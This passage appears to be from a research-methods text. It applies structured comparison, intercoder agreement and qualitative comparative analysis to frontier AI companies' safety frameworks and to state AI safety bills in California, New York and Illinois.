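George and Bennett divide the design of a study into five tasks: stating the objective, specifying the variables, selecting the cases, deciding how to describe variation, and writing the questions. Suppose the objective is to explain why some companies make stronger commitments than others to hold back a dangerous model. The outcome is the strength of the commitment, and the suspected causes are competition, learning from experience and expected regulation. The cases are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. All three fall under California's SB 53, so comparing them at a single date can't show that law's effect.

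Describing the variation takes more thought. George and his co-author Richard Smoke found it unproductive to sort cases of deterrence into successes and failures, and instead identified several types of failure, each with its own explanation. A company can also weaken a promise by dropping a risk, adding an exception, narrowing the set of attackers it guards against or testing less often. Competition might explain a new exception but not a change in the testing schedule.

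The answers below come mainly from Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026). Some rest on secondary accounts, which a full study would check against the originals. Fortune (2025) is the source for OpenAI's clause on rivals, Rijo's *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI* (2026) for Google's thresholds, and the tracking site ConductAtlas for Google's approval step.

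| Question | Anthropic, version 3.4 (July 2026) | OpenAI, version 2 (April 2025) | Google DeepMind, version 3.1 (April 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which dangers does the company track? | Chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, automated research | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI self-improvement | Weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, manipulation, automated AI research and misalignment |
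| When does help with biological weapons become dangerous? | When it significantly helps people with basic technical training make and use a weapon that could be catastrophic | When it meaningfully helps novices create known threats, compared with the tools of 2021 | When it adds expected harm at severe scale, compared with having no generative AI |
| When does the company promise to hold a model back? | When it has a clear lead, or when all rivals at that level have strong safety measures | Until safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk: before release at High, and during development too at Critical | Until an internal body approves a written safety case, for broad releases |
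| Can rivals' conduct change the promise? | Yes, the promise depends on it | Yes, if a rival has released a similar model | Unclear: Google notes that its security measures work fully only if the industry adopts them |
| Who inside the company judges the risk? | The chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer; also the board and the trust if the case rests on rivals' risks | A Safety Advisory Group approves the threat models | A designated governance body |
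| Who outside the company checks? | A reviewer, if a report on a "highly capable" model has major redactions; a yearly check of procedure | A companion document of May 2026 has a chapter on outside experts | Outside parties "where required or appropriate" |
| Who can change the framework? | The board, after consulting the trust | No answer in these sources | No answer in these sources |
| Does the company explain changes? | Yes, in a log that goes back to 2023 | In a post announcing the revision | In a change log |

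The second row shows why the wording of a question matters. All three companies describe dangerous help with weapons, but OpenAI compares a model with the tools of 2021, while Google compares it with a world without generative AI. A model that adds little to the first baseline would also add little to the second, but as the baselines diverge, the same test result could put a model over one company's threshold and not the other's.

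Yes-or-no answers in the rows on holding back and on rivals would hide a difference between Anthropic and OpenAI. Both loosen their promises when rivals are reckless, but their defaults are opposite. OpenAI's duty to add safeguards stands unless a rival's release triggers the exception, whereas Anthropic's firm promise to delay applies only when it has clear evidence of its own lead or strong evidence that rivals are careful. If rivals' behavior is unknown, OpenAI's promise still applies and Anthropic's does not, although Anthropic adds that it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases.

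The table is only the start of the second phase, in which the researcher writes a report on each case. Before going further, the researcher would return to the documents to check the blanks in the table. George and Bennett suggest beginning each report with "soaking and poking", reading widely and putting the events in order. The researcher then scores the variables by stated criteria and explains the outcome, taking other scholars' explanations seriously. A report can include features peculiar to one company, such as Anthropic's trust, as long as it also answers the common questions. In the third phase, the researcher brings the reports together and asks what they imply for the theory.

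### Two comparisons of the same twelve frameworks

METR began comparing company frameworks in August 2024 with three of them, and the December 2025 edition of *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* covers twelve. METR looked for nine elements, listed the frameworks containing each one and quoted the relevant passages. All twelve companies describe safeguards on deployment, some form of accountability and a way of updating the policy. Nine set conditions for halting deployment and eight for halting development. Only seven state an intention to draw out a model's full capabilities when testing it.

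METR gives no scores, but its lists can be used to count how many of the nine elements each company has. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft have all nine. Amazon has eight, Magic seven, xAI six, Naver and NVIDIA five each, and Cohere four.

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, graded twelve frameworks much more severely. The group, from SaferAI, adapted 65 criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall under four headings: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the whole process. For each of the 780 judgments, the group published a score, supporting quotations, its reasoning and suggestions for improvement. Anthropic came first with 34% and Cohere last with 8%. The median was 18%. A company that matched the best of the twelve on every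 criterion would score 54%.

A framework with all nine of METR's elements can still earn only about a third of SaferAI's points. METR checks whether each element is present, while Stelling and colleagues measure how close the company comes to a standard borrowed from much older industries. They acknowledge that low scores may be natural in such a young field. Scores on individual criteria are often more informative than the totals. No company reached 25% on stating how much risk it will accept, and seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audit. Anthropic scored 75% for having an executive responsible for risk, but the median score was zero.

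### How criteria, weights and coders move a score

A company's score depends on what the researcher chose to count. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that they assess the presence of commitments, not their quality, so a company can gain points by describing a practice that it performs badly. The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index is broader, with 33 indicators in six domains, and covers much that companies do outside their frameworks. It could rank the same companies differently from an index limited to frameworks without either being wrong.

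A company's total score also depends on how its results are weighted. In the SaferAI study, a company could reach 54% by copying its peers, with 75% on governance, 54% on treating risks, 47% on identifying them and 39% on analysing them. Weighting the four equally gives that total, since (75 + 54 + 47 + 39) / 4 is about 54. If governance counted for 40% and the other three for 20% each, the total would be 58%. If analysis counted for 40% instead, it would be 51%.

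Those shifts are small, but weights can also reverse a ranking. Suppose company X scores 60 on governance and 10 on risk analysis, and company Y scores 20 and 40. With equal weights, X leads by 35 to 30. If risk analysis counts for 70%, Y leads by 34 to 25. Neither set of weights is inherently correct, so readers should trust a difference in rank only if it holds under several reasonable sets of weights.

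Coders turn the text of each framework into answers. If one coder gives 25 points for a vague mention and another gives none, and they differ this way on a third of equally weighted criteria, their totals differ by about eight points, nearly half the median score in the SaferAI study. Many such disagreements come from discretionary wording. Stelling and colleagues found that most companies use phrases such as "may consider" for actions as serious as pausing development, so a coder has to decide whether the phrase is a commitment.

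To check agreement, two people code the same documents separately, using written rules with an example for each possible answer. Suppose both answer "Does the company set conditions for halting development?" for twelve frameworks, and each says yes to eight. They agree on seven of the yeses and three of the noes, so they agree on 10 of 12 frameworks, or 83%. But two coders who each said yes to eight frameworks at random would also agree quite often. The expected rate is (8/12)² + (4/12)², or 0.556. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure, removes that share:

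κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.833 − 0.556) / (1 − 0.556) = 0.625

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would give. With only twelve frameworks, the estimate is rough. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.15 to 1, so the researcher would want more documents or more questions before relying on it.

Kappa can also be low when the coders have done nothing wrong. METR found some form of accountability in all twelve frameworks. If one coder answered yes for all twelve and the other for eleven, they would agree on 92% of frameworks, but chance agreement would also be 92%, so kappa would be zero. This happens because the question hardly distinguishes the frameworks. "Must someone outside the company review the risk assessment?" would distinguish them better.

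Graded scores need a weighted kappa, which treats a 25-point gap as a smaller disagreement than a 75-point gap. For more than two coders, researchers often use Krippendorff's alpha, which follows the same logic. They should report agreement for each question, measured before the coders discussed their differences. A language model can serve as one of the coders, though it makes its own errors.

The quotations and reasoning behind the SaferAI scores are public, so anyone can run such a check. Recoding a random tenth of the 780 judgments would estimate the rate of agreement to within about nine percentage points. The new coder should see the criterion and the framework but not the published score.

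Large teams need supervision as well as written rules. George and Bennett contrast two collaborative books. The eminent contributors to Robert Dahl's study of political oppositions in Western democracies wrote largely as they pleased, and Dahl had to work out the comparison afterwards. For their study of how the US Senate ratified arms control treaties, Michael Krepon and Dan Caldwell checked each author's work against common guidelines and intervened when someone departed from them.

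Two coders who follow the same rules can agree on a wrong answer, such as a reading that the company itself would reject. Readers without common rules may not agree even on the direction of a change. OpenAI revised its framework in April 2025, and *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (OpenAI, 2025) promised "stronger requirements" for reducing risk. Fortune stressed what the company had relaxed, including that it would consider releasing "high risk" models once it had reduced the dangers. The blog AI Lab Watch, in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, called the new version "clearly better" but underspecified, and welcomed its attention to misaligned models inside the company.

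Asking separate questions resolves much of this. OpenAI loosened its framework by no longer tracking persuasion and by adding the exception for rivals, and tightened it by giving more space to misalignment. The change on "high risk" models is harder to code. The 2023 version limited the risk that remained after safeguards, while the 2025 version sorts models by what they could do without safeguards. Part of the apparent loosening may therefore be a change in what "high" describes.

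### The same company over time

Researchers can also compare the same company at different times, as Lijphart suggested for countries. Anthropic is the easiest to follow because it had issued nine versions of its framework by July 2026 and keeps a log of the changes. Google DeepMind had issued four.

| Revision | Change | Direction | Reason the company gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, October 2024 | Lengthened the interval between full assessments from three months to six | Looser | Teams were testing often instead of testing well |
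| OpenAI, April 2025 | Stopped tracking persuasion and added an exception for rivals' releases | Looser | A sharper focus on the risks that matter most |
| Anthropic, May 2025 | Excluded sophisticated insiders from the threats its current security standard covers | Looser | The relevant dangers do not depend on insiders stealing a model |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | Made its promise to halt without adequate safeguards depend on rivals | Looser | A lone pause could leave the world less safe |
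| Google DeepMind, April 2026 | Added lower warning levels and raised its recommended security | Tighter | Protection against outside attackers and insiders |
| Anthropic, April 2026 | Let the trust request outside review of risk reports | Tighter | None in the log |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Guaranteed unredacted reports to at least 200 employees, where all staff with regular clearance had received them | Looser | Some information is too sensitive to share so widely |

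Anthropic and Google changed their protections against insiders in opposite directions within a year of each other. Anthropic gave a reason specific enough to check. It listed the threats its standard is meant to stop and argued that a few employees stealing a model would add little to them. But Anthropic put that standard into force for the first time eight days after the change, so it may have settled the details because it was about to need them, or relaxed them because it could not meet them. The public log would look the same in either case, but the internal documents would differ.

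Stelling and colleagues found that some commitments had weakened over time without clear justification, and they argue that outsiders can't tell adaptation from backsliding without change logs. But relying on these logs biases comparisons against companies that keep detailed ones. Anthropic accounts for most of the entries in the table above partly because it records so much. A company that publishes rarely and explains little would look more consistent.

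Lijphart's warning about such comparisons applies here too. By February 2026, Anthropic's rivals had stronger models, SB 53 was in force and Anthropic had two more years of experience with its own rules. Anthropic gave two reasons for rewriting its policy. Anthropic (2026) attributed the rewrite to what it had learned about the policy's benefits and shortcomings, while the new policy describes the change as "driven by a collective action problem", in which developers with the weakest protections set the pace.

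### Competition, learning or regulation

Outside readers divide along similar lines. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, writes that Anthropic abandoned many commitments, including one not to proceed if doing so would be dangerous, and cited competition as its reason. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a first-person defence of the rewrite on the Effective Altruism Forum, asks critics to judge the changes on their merits. It argues that good policies should be hard to change for bad reasons, and that people should feel able to admit mistakes. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* argues that honesty about constraints is better than promises a company won't keep, but raises the concern that other companies would use the rewrite as an excuse.

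If competition drove the change, Anthropic should have relaxed the promises that could delay a release and left alone those that were easy to keep. Drafts should date from after a rival's advance, and the people discussing them should have mentioned falling behind. Anthropic wrote that the situation it feared had "not yet arisen", so it would have to have been responding to competition it anticipated, and a study would need evidence of what executives expected.

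If a company changed its rules because it learned from experience, there should be records of specific problems that predate any commercial pressure, such as a test that gave no usable answer. Some rules should also have been tightened and others loosened, since experience should show that some were too lax. Anthropic's policy reports that lists of required controls had proved "overly rigid" and that its threshold for automated research was hard to define. But nearly every company that relaxed a rule would describe the change as learning, so such statements do little to distinguish this explanation from the others. Memos from staff who asked for the change before it became convenient would be stronger evidence.

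A company that expects regulation might relax its voluntary promises because it thinks the law will cover the same ground, or because it fears the law will hold it to whatever it has written. SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million when a company violates its own framework, though Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation is still legally unclear. Under either explanation, we would expect hard promises to disappear around the dates when a law passes or takes effect, and lawyers to have asked for the cuts.

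Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite came in the second month of SB 53, which fits the explanation that legal risk led it to soften its voluntary policy. But Anthropic addresses the law's requirements in a separate compliance document, and if only that document carries legal risk, it had less reason to soften the voluntary policy. OpenAI divided its commitments in the same way in May 2026, presenting a new Frontier Governance Framework as its response to the California law and the EU's code of practice while keeping the Preparedness Framework as the foundation (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI had already loosened the Preparedness Framework in April 2025, five months before Newsom signed SB 53, so the enacted law cannot explain that revision, though expected European rules could.

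To tell these explanations apart, a study would code every changed provision for its direction and for how long it could delay a release. It would also record the dates of drafts, competitors' releases and legal deadlines, and look for periods when one of the suspected causes was absent. Some of the explanations may turn out to be compatible, since George and Bennett observe that apparent rivals sometimes explain different parts of an event. For example, learning might explain why Anthropic dropped its lists of controls, while competition might explain the new conditions on pausing. George and Bennett advise keeping both explanations if the evidence can't separate them.

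### What companies write and what they do

METR and SaferAI describe the contents of companies' safety frameworks. Their findings don't show why companies wrote the frameworks, and whether the Seoul summit prompted them depends on what would have happened without it. The findings also don't show whether a framework changed anyone's conduct, and Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that documented commitments may not reflect actual practice.

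In late 2026, a company's conduct changed while its written policy stayed the same. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported that on November 30 Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up. Two days later, Anthropic still listed version 3.4, in effect since July, as its current policy. An unchanged policy can explain the pause only if something newly triggered one of its clauses, for example evidence that the company had a clear lead. To find out, a researcher would need the date of the decision and Anthropic's risk assessment from the month of the pause, and a high or low score for the policy would not help.

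OpenAI has tied its conduct more explicitly to its framework. In September 2026, it announced in *Path to Astra* that its Astra model was the first to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity and required stronger safeguards. But OpenAI was already rewriting the framework in August. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported that the rewrite came after Astra approached that threshold, and that new monitoring added about 20% to computing costs. The company may have learned from the breach, or it may have found the old rules too expensive once they applied. The final text would fit both explanations unless it clearly removed or kept the expensive requirements.

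Google's case has a similar gap. Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reported on September 30 that Google would withhold Gemini 4 Argon from the public for now. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published in October, assesses the model against the framework's capability levels. This shows that Google applied the framework, but not that it would have released Argon to everyone without the framework.

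A study of conduct would therefore take release decisions as its cases and ask the same questions of each. Did a test result cross a threshold the company had already set? Did the company delay, restrict or change the model afterwards? Had it planned to do so before the result came in? Much of the available evidence comes from the companies. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that the company finished a red-teaming goal in October 2026, ahead of its January 2027 target, by its own assessment. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes a pilot from November 2026 in which four outside organisations, including METR, evaluate its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring. Assessors inside a company could see whether a safeguard was running on the day a model was released, which can't be learned from reading the framework.

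## Comparing state bills on frontier AI to find causes

Asking the same questions of every case gives a researcher a list of differences. To infer a cause from them, researchers often rely on two rules that Mill published in 1843, both of which eliminate possible causes.

The method of difference compares a success with an otherwise similar failure. The researcher discards every circumstance the two share, because a shared circumstance can't explain why the results differ. The method of agreement compares cases that all have the outcome. The researcher discards every circumstance that any of them lacks, because the outcome occurred without it. In both methods, the researcher concludes that whatever remains is the cause. The modern names are easy to mix up because a most-similar design uses the method of difference and a most-different design uses the method of agreement.

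In 1991 Lieberson showed that these rules assume the outcome has a single cause that always produces it, with no role for chance. They also assume that the researcher has listed the real cause and measured it correctly. In Lieberson's example, two drunk drivers are on the road and only one crashes. The method of difference eliminates drink as a cause because both drivers had been drinking.

The same errors are easy to make with bills. If a governor signs half of all AI bills at random, a veto followed by a signature will occur a quarter of the time, and a researcher will find some difference between the two bills and attribute the outcomes to it. If one state passes a law because of an expert report and another because a large developer asked for it, a researcher using the method of agreement will discard both causes, since neither was present in both states. A researcher whose list of possible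 causes omits the real one may instead choose a factor that happened to accompany it.

### SB 1047 and SB 53 side by side

The two California bills that Newsom acted on exactly a year apart are about as close to a most-similar pair as AI governance offers. The table below draws mainly on an analysis of SB 53 by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025). Company positions come from Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024) and Lima-Strong's *California Signed A Landmark AI Safety Law. What To Know About SB53* (2025). Pre-emption means that federal law overrides state law.

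| | Circumstance | SB 1047 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same | State, governor, lead author | California, Newsom, Wiener | California, Newsom, Wiener |
| | Legislature | Passed by wide margins | Passed by wide margins |
| | Models covered | Over 10²⁶ training operations | Over 10²⁶ training operations |
| | Side provisions | Whistleblower protection, public computing cluster | Whistleblower protection, public computing cluster |
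| | Comprehensive federal AI law | None | None |
| Different | Main duties | Take safety precautions before training, including a way to shut the model down | Publish a safety framework and a report on each model, and report incidents within 15 days |
| | Releasing a dangerous model | Banned | No ban |
| | Independent audits | Required | Removed before passage |
| | Largest fine | 10% of the cost of training compute, 30% for repeat offences | $1 million per violation |
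| | Governor's help with drafting | None, according to Wiener | Some, according to Wiener |
| | AI companies | Anthropic cautiously in favour; OpenAI, Google and Meta against | Anthropic in favour; OpenAI and Meta welcomed the law but had not championed it |
| | California Chamber of Commerce | Opposed | Opposed unless amended |
| | Expert report | Commissioned after the veto | Published in June 2025 |
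| | Pre-emption | Opponents asked for a national approach | Senate had struck out a ban on state AI laws; talk of a federal standard continued |

The shared circumstances rule out some explanations. Astral Codex Ten, a blog that told the story from the supporters' side, reports that SB 1047 passed the Assembly 49–15 and the Senate 29–9. It also cites a poll, whose wording both sides had agreed on, in which Californians favoured the bill 62% to 25%. Weak support among legislators or voters therefore doesn't explain the veto. The shared circumstances may still have mattered, since another governor might have signed both bills or neither.

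Nine differences remain, but the method of difference allows only one. Any one or more of the nine could have changed the outcome, which leaves 2⁹ − 1 = 511 possible explanations. The list is also incomplete. Lima-Strong reports that Nancy Pelosi and other senior federal officials from California shared the industry's concerns about SB 1047, so a tenth row would compare their positions on SB 1047 and SB 53.

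The differences aren't independent of each other either. Newsom convened the expert group because he had vetoed SB 1047. Wiener's office revised SB 53 after the group reported, and legislators then narrowed it further. Anthropic's letter of support, which the committee reprints, describes confidential summaries of internal risk assessments, a provision that came out of that narrowing. So the milder text may have led to at least part of the company's support. Treating the report, text and endorsement as rival causes would overlook that one may have led to the next.

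### Evidence from inside the two California cases

A researcher can learn more by checking each explanation against what people wrote and did at the time. Newsom's later signing of SB 53 helps test the reasons he gave for vetoing SB 1047 (Newsom 2024). He objected that SB 1047 covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public "a false sense of security". But SB 53 uses the same compute threshold and reserves its heaviest duties for companies with more than $500 million in revenue. He also objected that SB 1047 took no account of whether companies deployed a system in high-risk settings, and SB 53 doesn't either. Unless he changed his mind within a year, neither objection was decisive.

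Newsom's other objections to SB 1047 are more consistent with his later decision to sign SB 53. He thought SB 1047 imposed strict standards on even basic uses of large models, whereas SB 53 mostly requires disclosure. He also wanted rules based on evidence about how AI was developing, and by 2025 he had the expert report, which he called a roadmap in *Governor Newsom's SB-53 Signing Message* (Newsom, 2025). But a signing message may give a respectable reason rather than his actual one, so the amendments are better evidence of the report's influence.

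Those amendments show that the experts did not get everything they wanted. They had stressed independent evaluation, but legislators removed the audits that SB 53 would have required from 2030. They had also cautioned against thresholds based on company size, but legislators raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million. The committee lists both changes among those meant to address opponents' concerns. Industry pressure therefore shaped the text in ways that the report's influence can't explain, but this doesn't show that Newsom would have vetoed a bill with audits.

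Astral Codex Ten instead attributes the veto to wealthy investors who opposed the bill, above all Ron Conway, who donated $200,000 to Newsom's side in the 2021 recall campaign and apparently lobbied against SB 1047. The account relies on anonymous sources from the losing side, who had reason to prefer this explanation to one in which their bill was badly written. Industry pressure also failed to stop SB 53, although Industry Insider's *Newsom Signs Hot-Button AI Frontier Bill* reports that some of the industry's largest names spent millions of dollars on a late campaign against it. That counts against the general claim that Newsom does what the industry wants, but not against the narrower claim that particular donors cared about SB 1047 and had no strong view of SB 53. To test the narrower claim, a researcher would need to know whether Conway lobbied on SB 53.

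Some opponents changed their position when the text changed. The California Chamber of Commerce insisted in its *Floor Alert* (2024) that no amount of fine-tuning could fix SB 1047, but a year later it said that the latest amendments to SB 53 had meaningfully improved that bill. Dean Ball, a policy analyst who opposed SB 1047, had suggested breaking it into smaller bills on audits, whistleblowers and transparency. AiNews reports that in August 2025 he praised SB 53 for its restraint and gave it a realistic chance of becoming law. These shifts suggest that the objections were partly about content. But a company that wanted no law at all would also have complained about the content, so Ball's shift may be stronger evidence because he had no product to protect.

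Wiener's comments suggest another explanation. In *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill* (Office of Senator Scott Wiener), he complains that he would have welcomed the governor's objections while the bill could still change. In *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (Office of the Governor of California, 2025), he thanks Newsom for helping to refine the legislation. Perhaps the governor's office told him in 2025 what it would accept, which it had not done in 2024, and the milder text resulted from that negotiation.

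Public statements can't settle the matter, but internal records might.

| Explanation | What internal records should contain if it is right |
|---|---|
| Milder text | Staff memos from September 2024 objecting to the release ban or the fines, and requests for specific cuts in 2025 |
| Expert report | No commitment to sign SB 53 before June 2025, and advice afterwards that checks the bill against the report |
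| Company positions | Cuts that closely follow company letters, and staff citing Anthropic's support before the decision |
| Pre-emption | Staff arguing that a signed law would strengthen California's hand in Washington |

### New York and Illinois

New York allows a closer comparison than California because one bill there had two texts. The legislature passed the RAISE Act on June 12, 2025. According to City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025), Governor Kathy Hochul responded with a complete rewrite taken almost word for word from California's SB 53, and at first treated it as her best offer. The sponsors won back a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, where Hochul had proposed California's 15 days. They lost a ban on releasing unsafe models and a rule that would have used computing cost instead of revenue to decide which companies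 the law covered.

Hochul signed the RAISE Act on December 19, after legislators agreed to amend it the following year. In her approval message, quoted in Berman and Oberfield's *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation* (2025), she complained that the original bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) quotes the line in which she signs on the basis of the agreement. The state, governor, sponsors and year were the same for the original bill and the agreed version, but she accepted only the agreed version.

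This is good evidence that the text mattered to Hochul, but it doesn't show that she would have vetoed the first version. New York governors can bargain for amendments after a bill has passed, so she may have demanded changes simply because she could get them. The pressure behind her demand is also unclear, though Senator Andrew Gounardes, one of the sponsors, accused technology and venture capital interests of trying to write the law themselves.

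Illinois adds a case in which the largest developers supported the bill. OpenAI and Anthropic both backed SB 315, as Dougherty reports, though the trade group TechNet objected to its annual audits. Schweikert's *Bill Regulating Powerful AI Models Advances* (2026) reports that legislators announced the text on May 13, 2026, and that the Senate passed it 52–5. The House passed it unanimously. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* reports that OpenAI saw the three similar state laws as the basis for a national standard, an approach it calls "reverse federalism".

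OpenAI had opposed SB 1047, which also required audits, so audits alone probably don't explain its opposition. Its position on liability is a better clue. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI also backed another Illinois bill, SB 3444, that would exempt frontier developers from liability for some catastrophes, including those that kill or seriously injure at least 100 people. Anthropic opposed it. SB 1047 had included large penalties for harm, and a company could support disclosure rules while trying to limit what it might have to pay after a disaster.

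The method of agreement looks for factors common to all three signed laws. It eliminates an expert report commissioned by the governor, because accounts of the New York and Illinois laws mention none. It also eliminates an earlier veto. The shared features include disclosure duties, no ban on releasing dangerous models, and a Democratic governor. But New York and Illinois copied much of their text, so the three laws were not independent choices.

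### A truth table for four bills

Qualitative comparative analysis (QCA), which the sociologist Charles Ragin introduced in 1987, drops Mill's assumption of a single cause. The researcher codes each case for the presence (1) or absence (0) of several conditions and lists the combinations in a truth table. Here, L means the bill does not ban releasing dangerous models, S means a leading developer supported the bill, R means the governor had an expert report, and P means an active federal push to override state AI laws was under way.

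| Bill | L | S | R | P | Signed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| SB 53 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| RAISE Act, as agreed | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| SB 315 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Several of these codes depend on judgment. New York gets a 1 for the federal push because, as Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025) reports, President Trump had signed an order against state AI laws a week earlier. It gets a 0 for developer support because the sponsors say in the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025) that they won despite millions in lobbying by Big Tech firms. A researcher who found a developer endorsing the final text would change that code to 1.

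People also disagree about how strict SB 1047 was. Zvi Mowshowitz argued on the blog thezvi that it mostly required companies to have a policy, disclose it and follow it. Kohler and Klaus (2024), in *A Heated California Debate Offers Lessons for AI Safety Governance*, described the bill's approach as "trust but verify". A year later Anthropic used the same phrase for SB 53, which it contrasted with SB 1047's technical mandates. Comparing bills on a specific criterion, such as whether the text bans the release of dangerous models, avoids much of this disagreement.

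A condition is necessary if the outcome never occurs without it, and sufficient if the outcome always occurs when it is present. In the table, developer support is neither, since SB 1047 had it and failed, while the RAISE Act lacked it and passed. The expert report isn't necessary, and although it passes the test for sufficiency, it does so with only one case. L and P both match the outcome in every case, so either could be necessary, sufficient or both. We can't use the table to distinguish between them because their columns are identical.

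QCA simplifies the table by merging successful rows that differ in just one condition. SB 53 and SB 315 differ only in R, so R drops out and leaves L, S and P. The RAISE Act and SB 315 differ only in S, which leaves L and P without R. The result is two recipes for a signed law:

1. no release ban, developer support and a federal push
2. no release ban, no expert report and a federal push

The second includes the absence of a report in the explanation, which is hard to believe. That condition appears because no bill in the table had a report and a federal push but lacked developer support.

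Gaps like this are called limited diversity. Four yes-or-no conditions have 2⁴ = 16 possible combinations, and four bills can fill at most four of them. The other twelve are empty, and there are 2¹² = 4,096 ways to guess which of those twelve hypothetical bills a governor would sign. Adding a fifth condition would double the number of combinations to 32 without adding any bills. To simplify further, the software must assume outcomes for some of the empty combinations. Under the assumptions that simplify most, the four bills reduce to two equally good answers, L alone or P alone.

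New York's original text can help choose between these answers. During the federal push, Hochul would not sign that text as written, and it contained a release ban. If it counts as a fifth row, a federal push is not sufficient for a signature, and only L still fits every row. That conclusion depends on treating a renegotiation as a failure and counting one bill twice.

With so few cases, a condition can also easily fit the outcome perfectly by chance. Suppose a researcher tries ten conditions unrelated to the outcome, each equally likely to be 0 or 1 for any bill. Each condition has a 2/16 chance of matching the outcome in all four bills or being its exact opposite in all four. The chance that at least one of the ten does so is 1 − (7/8)¹⁰, or about 74%. Researchers should therefore report how many conditions they tried and justify each one before coding the cases.

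QCA has an advantage over Mill's methods when several routes lead to the same outcome (equifinality). California enacted a law after a veto, an expert report and a new bill. New York rewrote a bill that had already passed, and Illinois adapted other states' laws with the developers' support. The method of agreement rules out the expert report as a cause because New York and Illinois passed laws without one, whereas QCA can keep it as part of California's route. But with only four bills, a researcher can give every law its own route, in which case the analysis only describes what happened in each state.

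Even a simple fact can be hard to code when sources disagree. Dougherty writes that New York requires a single audit when a developer first becomes large enough for the law to apply, but NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) reports that New York dropped the audit rule it had initially passed. How to code a condition for audits depends on which account is right, so the researcher should check the statute.

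### Eight countries and three conditions

Sun and Chen (2025), in *Destined for Balance*, used fuzzy-set QCA to explain why some countries govern AI through central government while others spread the work among local governments, companies and civil society. They compared the United States, China, Germany, France, Singapore, India, Brazil and Russia on income, AI research capacity and ethical risk. Fuzzy-set QCA gives each country a score between 0 and 1 on each condition.

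They found that high income with strong research capacity leads to decentralised governance. Weak research capacity leads to centralised governance when combined with either high income or high ethical risk. The following truth table treats scores above 0.5 as high.

| Income | Research capacity | Ethical risk | Countries, with decentralisation scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Strong | High | United States 0.88, China 0.97 |
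| High | Strong | Low | Germany 0.69, Singapore 0.18 |
| High | Weak | Low | France 0.52, Russia 0.02 |
| High | Weak | High | Brazil 0.32 |
| Low | Weak | High | India 0.18 |

Three conditions have eight combinations, and the countries fill five. No country has low income and strong research capacity, so the study can't show whether income matters once research is strong. The published figures confirm this. Fuzzy-set QCA measures how closely a condition comes to being sufficient by its consistency:

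consistency = Σ min(X, Y) / Σ X

X is a country's score on the condition and Y is its score on the outcome. For research capacity alone, the ratio is 2.91 / 3.38, or 0.86. Adding income as a second condition gives the same figure, because no country scores higher on research than on income. Sun and Chen also call income a necessary condition for decentralised governance, but seven of the eight countries score above 0.5 on income, so it would appear necessary for almost any outcome.

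The second row contains Germany and Singapore, which share the same conditions but have opposite outcomes. The row's consistency, calculated from the published scores, is 1.68 / 2.05, or 0.82. That passes the study's threshold of 0.80, but not the 0.85 that Sun and Chen used to check the result. At the higher threshold, decentralised governance also requires high ethical risk. Sun and Chen acknowledge that the original combination is not robust, but they still treat income and research capacity as important.

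The study's measure of decentralisation is a more serious problem. The index counts local AI policies, open models and datasets, and developer communities, among other things. China scores as more decentralised than the United States, which may reflect the number of its local policies and models more than who holds power. The measure of research capacity includes the number of AI systems a country has developed. A country that builds more systems will probably release more open ones, so the main finding may partly reflect an overlap between the two measures.

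The sample also has weaknesses. Sun and Chen chose countries that were relatively advanced in AI and had distinctive approaches to governing it, which comes close to choosing cases by their outcome. Germany and France are both subject to the EU AI Act, so they are not fully independent cases. The paper recommends a balance between central and decentralised governance but doesn't test whether the more balanced countries did better. The two routes to centralised governance still held under the stricter threshold. They fit Russia, Brazil and India, but France, which has high income and relatively weak research, is the exception.

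## Tracing how the EU's rules on general-purpose AI came about

Sun and Chen's scores for France and Germany can't show how either government came to its position on a particular rule. To find that out, a researcher has to study a single decision in detail. In December 2023, European Union negotiators agreed on rules for general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT. A month earlier, France, Germany and Italy had opposed any binding rules on the most powerful of these models.

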